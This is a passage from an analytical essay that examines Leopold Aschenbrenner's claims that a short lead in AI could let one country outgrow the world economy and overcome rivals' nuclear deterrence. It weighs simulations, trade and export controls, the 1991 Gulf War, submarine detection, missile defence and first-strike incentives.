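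These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma chose. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI technology increased by itself, without wider use or investment. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62% of all runs started with a positive value. A narrower range would have given very different totals. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. The simulations do support the more limited claim that a short head start can become a huge lead if AI progress drives further AI progress, but usually doesn't otherwise.

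### Trade, copying and export controls

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade with one another, together they form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. America's share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but if the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be a little over 70%, which is about the figure he gives.

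At the 30% annual growth that Aschenbrenner expects, a two-year lead in AI would raise America's share of world output from 25% to only 35%, and reaching half would take a lead of four and a half years. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would raise the share to 56%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so Davidson considers a bloc of countries more likely to succeed than one country alone.

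However, no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines required for advanced chip production, and the United States would have to reinvent them if it cut off trade. Davidson imagines that suddenly ending trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but argues that a leader could recover quickly and that merely threatening to do so would win it favourable terms. His argument depends on very high growth rates. An economy doubling every year would make up the loss in about 19 months, but one growing at 30% a year would need more than four years, which is longer than most governments stay in office.

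Davidson thinks copying is the hardest problem for a leader. Followers don't have to make the discoveries, and Japan and China both grew faster than the United States while they adopted existing technology. A rival can buy a robot and take it apart. AI companies also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and factory workers are outside the United States. In his example, American AI instructs workers in German factories to build robots, which then build more robots in Germany. American companies might still own some of those factories or take much of the profit. America's GDP could then rise sharply while the machinery for making weapons spread around the world.

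Preventing this would take a large government effort. The United States would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, and might lose the customers to Chinese companies. Davidson expects such an effort mainly if a small group seizes power, or if the United States and its allies decide to hold back authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips.

Aschenbrenner supports those controls but doubts they will keep China out of the race. He estimated in 2024 that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips for 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Tripling the manufacturing cost would therefore add at most about a quarter to the data centre's cost. He admits that the number of chips China can make is a bigger uncertainty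 than their price. That number would also limit a robot economy, since millions of robots would need chips to run their AI.

China could respond with controls on magnets and batteries, which would slow an American robot build-out at its most vulnerable stage, before new suppliers exist. Sytsma's simulations give some idea of when such measures work. In them, the follower restricts computing, supply chains and infrastructure when the leader's income reaches five times its own. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, medium-strength restrictions prevented it in 68% when AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6% when it was. Acting earlier helped in both scenarios.

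A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder after an intelligence explosion. AI systems would do the research, so no people would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The claim about copying is plausible for research secrets but less so for products, which customers can still take apart. Rivals would also have time to catch up if AI progress levelled off while the factories still had years of growth ahead.

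Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If the company acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories and had nine months before competitors matched its AI, it would need to double that stock every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He originally thought this unlikely because he expects the first doublings to take about a year, but he now finds it more plausible if the company has already been through an intelligence explosion.

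A lead on Earth might also not last, since the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking control of resources in space, where all but about a billionth of the Sun's energy goes. He considers it an open question whether a country with 60% of world output could seize much more than 60% of those resources.

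## Checking the claims about military technology and nuclear deterrence

If two countries started with equal economies and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 2%, the first economy would be only about 1.6 times as large as the second after two years. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of one to three years could decide a war therefore has to depend on better weapons. Situational Awareness lists many such weapons, several of which would not need robot factories.

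| Claim | What it requires | Robot factories needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking shuts down an opposing military | Computing power and a way into its networks | No |
| New biological weapons | A laboratory | No |
| Better analysis finds submarines and missile trucks | Data from existing sensors | No |
| Drone swarms threaten a country's leaders | Drones in limited numbers | No, ordinary factories could make them |
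| New sensor networks cover the oceans | Sensors in very large numbers | Probably, if they have to be ready quickly |
| Mouse-sized drones sabotage nuclear forces | New designs, and millions or billions of drones | Yes |
| Thousands of interceptors meet each missile | Mass production of interceptors | Yes |

If Aschenbrenner is right about hacking, slow progress in robotics would not protect the country that is behind. Most of his other claims, though, depend on hardware that somebody has to test, build and learn to use.

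### What the Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that technology can decide a war is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and by his account the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's technology being 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

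If superintelligence speeds up military progress as much as he expects, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead. A one-year lead, the low end of his range, would equal it only if progress were about twice as fast as he expects.

The casualty figures are roughly right. About half of the 292 died from causes other than enemy action, so the fighting was even more one-sided than the total suggests. The 100-hour figure is misleading, however, because six weeks of bombing came first. The military analyst Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), estimates that air attacks destroyed 48% of Iraq's tanks in the area and left about 2,000, which implies that Iraq lost some 1,850 before the ground war began. Biddle also concludes that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, contrary to Aschenbrenner's account, although it won several of the most important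 battles with roughly equal numbers.

Biddle mainly argues that technology alone did not produce the result. The US Marines attacked mostly with tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights and modern armour of the Army's Abrams, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At an Army training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with Abrams tanks almost always lost mock battles to a highly practised opponent simulating T-72s, the Soviet tanks that Iraq's best divisions used. Biddle concludes that the new weapons let skilled soldiers punish Iraqi mistakes far more severely than earlier weapons could have.

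He tested this on the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops destroyed a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which revealed their positions without protecting them. Their outposts also gave no warning of the attack. Analysts reconstructed the battle minute by minute and reran it in a computer simulation under different conditions.

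| What the analysts changed | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| The Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| The Iraqi outposts give warning | About 2 |
| The Iraqis do both | Almost 50 |
| The Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| The Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| The Americans advance in a straggling formation | More than 25 |

Fifty vehicles would have been more than 70% of the American force. A simulation of one battle is limited evidence, and other analysts disagreed with Biddle. Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill would have been enough for a rout. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle replied that routs are common, but that a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory needs explaining. Aschenbrenner needs this rarer result because he says the leader could destroy a rival's military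 power without significant casualties of its own.

The Gulf War is therefore good evidence of what a lead of 20 to 30 years can do to an army that makes Iraq's mistakes. A well-trained rival would probably do better, but it would have to make almost no mistakes, since correcting either Iraqi error alone barely helped. Biddle also found that defenders can get away with fewer mistakes as the attacker's technology improves. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because his attacker might be far more than 30 years ahead and might get much of its tactical skill from AI. Biddle warned, though, that future weapons could overturn his conclusions. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war isn't evidence about whether a technical lead could defeat a country that has them.

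### Finding submarines and missile trucks

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. To do so, it would have to overcome the rival's secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will make this possible unless it advances very suddenly. They explain why in *Foreign Affairs* and in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

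Submarines are the hardest to find. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite radar images of submarines' faint surface wakes to detect patterns that human analysts miss. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years.

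*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is much closer to Aschenbrenner's view. Pimpale argues that the high cost of a disarming strike, rather than the laws of physics, has protected nuclear forces. Radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines, satellites with lasers could find stationary ones to a depth of 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. He expects AI-assisted research to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

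His own figures make that hard to believe. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for 49% to 69% of spending. Even if AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper, and much of the production cost is materials, welding and assembly. Cheaper parts might provide some of that saving, but the rest would probably require robots.

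The attacker also has to find almost everything at once, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is only 60%. If the country also has 100 missile trucks, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance of destroying each submarine and truck to have a 90% chance of destroying them all. Real chances would not be independent, since one good decoy or one software flaw could hide many targets at once.

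Missile trucks, which Russia and China drive between hiding places, are probably easier to find. Winter-Levy accepts that AI is well suited to searching huge numbers of satellite images, and Pimpale would look for the trucks with the same radar satellites as for submarines. Many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, hide real ones in tunnels and drive them faster. Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may improve deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

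Such windows have partly opened before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, but the Soviet Union was slow to respond to the danger.

Some strategists would accept a first strike that left a few enemy weapons intact. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, and a country that destroyed 295 of 300 enemy weapons would face retaliation from five instead of 300. Most academic specialists reply that even a handful of nuclear explosions in cities would be unacceptable. AI could therefore make a first strike more tempting without making it safe, depending on how much damage a government was willing to risk.

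### Small drones and missile defence

Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a country to find and sabotage its nuclear forces. He does not say how they would get enough power for the journey. The closest precedent is Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst who said that a single $500 drone had destroyed a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. The attack shows that cheap drones can reach part of a nuclear force and that a nuclear threat may not deter the attempt. But the bombers were parked in the open at known locations, and Russia kept its submarines and land-based missiles.

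Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence is an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of some 300 missiles. The remaining 1% would be three missiles, a minor failure with ordinary explosives but a catastrophe with nuclear warheads. Defending a small country is also far easier than defending a continent against long-range missiles, which travel at about 20 times the speed of sound.

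Wartime claims about interception also need checking. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9% of Patriot launches in the Gulf War, and weaker evidence for another 16%. The true success rate is unknown because the Army did not collect the necessary data.

Decoys could make the essay's thousands of interceptors per missile necessary. If a rival launched 300 missiles, each carrying one warhead and 99 decoys that the defender could not tell apart, a thousand interceptors per missile would allow ten shots at each object. If each shot had an independent 50% chance of success, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one warhead got through. This defense would require 300,000 interceptors, and it would not stop a bomb that arrived by ship.

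Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, so a country can always add missiles for less than its opponent must spend to stop them. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he forecasts only a tenfold cut, which would make the two prices equal. Decoys would then restore the missile builder's advantage unless AI could also recognise them. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

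### Attacking the chain of command

A country might also prevent retaliation by cutting off its rival's leaders from their nuclear forces. This is the most plausible military use of AI that needs no factories. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider it the hardest to assess, because both the weaknesses and the defences are secret. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications facilities. An AI system very good at finding software flaws could plausibly disrupt some of them.

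Disrupting all of them would be much harder. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and different systems use different software or none. Retaliation may not need an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that hackers could disable a country's launch system outright, though he expects they could confuse or delay it. A delay of an hour might be enough if the attacker had already found the submarines, but would achieve little otherwise.

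A government would also have to believe that its plan would work. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then stake American cities on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. This is some evidence that leaders hold back even when they have an overwhelming advantage, although they might behave differently if they expected to lose it within months.

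### From inventing a weapon to using it

An army fights with the weapons it has in service, however fast AI invents new ones. The Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that the coalition used in the 1991 Gulf War had entered service in the early 1980s, according to GAO, so the Army had years to train with them. At the Battle of 73 Easting, American crews hit with 85% of their shots.

AI could do most of the design work quickly and simulate many of the tests, but testing at home reveals less about weapons that rely heavily on the enemy's secrets. An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike, because no country can practise sinking another's submarines. It also couldn't try out malware on a rival's real command network without risking war, and a simulated network would be only as accurate as its spies' information about the real one.

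Such fast technological change would also make mass-produced weapons outdated sooner, because engineers have to stop changing a design before a factory can make it in large numbers. If technology advances by ten years every year and production takes two years, a weapon is 20 years out of date when it reaches the troops. Flexible robot factories would shorten the wait, which is another way the military claims depend on the industrial ones.

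Training may matter less than it did in 1991. Crews needed years to master the Abrams tank, but a software update could give every autonomous drone the same skill overnight. Commanders would still have to decide when to trust the drones and how to combine them with other forces. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig says AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

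If new weapons enter service as soon as AI invents them, the essay's dates imply that an advantage like the coalition's would come between 2030 and 2033. The table adds the delay between invention and service to these dates.

| Time from invention to service | Date of an advantage like the coalition's |
|---|---|
| None | 2030 to 2033 |
| Two years | 2032 to 2035 |
| Five years | 2035 to 2038 |

Aschenbrenner expects today's American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s, which leaves little or no time to test and produce new weapons. Two years is a plausible time for testing and producing drones, since Ukraine expanded its drone output enormously within a few years of Russia's invasion in 2022. Five years would be fast for a satellite network or a missile defence system. Pimpale's estimate of the mid-2030s for a disarming strike is therefore easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's date.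 Hacking is an exception because the leader could use it almost as soon as it had superintelligence.

The delay matters most if it is longer than the lead. Suppose the leader is two years ahead and its new weapons take five years to enter service. The rival would then have its own superintelligence for three years before facing the leader's new weapons. Its own new weapons would still arrive two years after the leader's, but the rival could spend those three years on decoys, extra missile trucks and other countermeasures that are quick to produce.

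Slow procurement can also hurt the defender. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would add a century of progress by 2040. By then, the last of the 12 currently planned US missile submarines would not yet have made its first patrol. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that changes to strategic defence systems generally take a very long time. A country with only a few large submarines could therefore be more vulnerable than one able to disperse hundreds of trucks.

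How much warning the defender gets depends on the method. The defender could see thousands of new satellites, or sensors across the ocean floor, years before they were ready, but would have no warning of better software for analysing existing satellite images, which Winter-Levy regards as one of the more dangerous possibilities. An industrial explosion would be safer in this respect than a sudden advance in software, because rivals could see it coming and respond.

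### The temptation to strike first

A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack while it still has one. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in a footnote, where he predicts a strong incentive to disable a rival's superintelligence clusters before the rival can turn its lead into physical power. The clusters are large, fixed and easy to see, so a country behind in AI could still hit them with ordinary missiles.

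*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the reasoning for a nuclear first strike as a simple formula. Let *V* be what a country gains from a successful strike, *π* the chance of success, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the loss from attacking, whatever the outcome. If waiting is safe and worth zero, the country gains by attacking when *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* is above zero, so *V* must exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. The next table sets *D* at 100 and *I* at 1.

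| Chance of a successful strike | Gain needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

Better sensors and interceptors could therefore make a first strike attractive long before it was certain to succeed. The formula leaves out moral restraint and treats the chance of success as known, though leaders would have only an estimate that nobody could test.

The model predicts that a race to AGI will be less stable than a nuclear standoff because it assumes that the losing country is left with almost nothing and cannot retaliate. Aschenbrenner has to prove that assumption. A country that loses the race but keeps its nuclear-armed submarines still has a great deal, including the ability to destroy the winner's cities. If its leaders are confident of that, they have much less reason to start a war over AI.

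Governments may lose confidence in their submarines before the submarines become vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that merely believing a rival can find nuclear weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence. A frightened government could build more warheads, allow junior officers to launch them, or automate the launch decision. Each of these steps protects the deterrent against a surprise attack but makes an accidental war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

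The speed of AI progress also affects the danger. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI improves gradually, the country behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, but that if a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, attacking may look less bad than waiting. Aschenbrenner forecasts a sudden change of this kind. As more governments believe his forecast, the incentive to attack grows, whether or not the forecast is true.

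Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on dangerous weapons. He hopes this would prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have the strongest reason to attack just before American victory became certain, so the offer might come too late. An earlier offer would require the United States to accept limits while it was still ahead, and Pimpale observes that arms control treaties have worked only when both sides gave something up.
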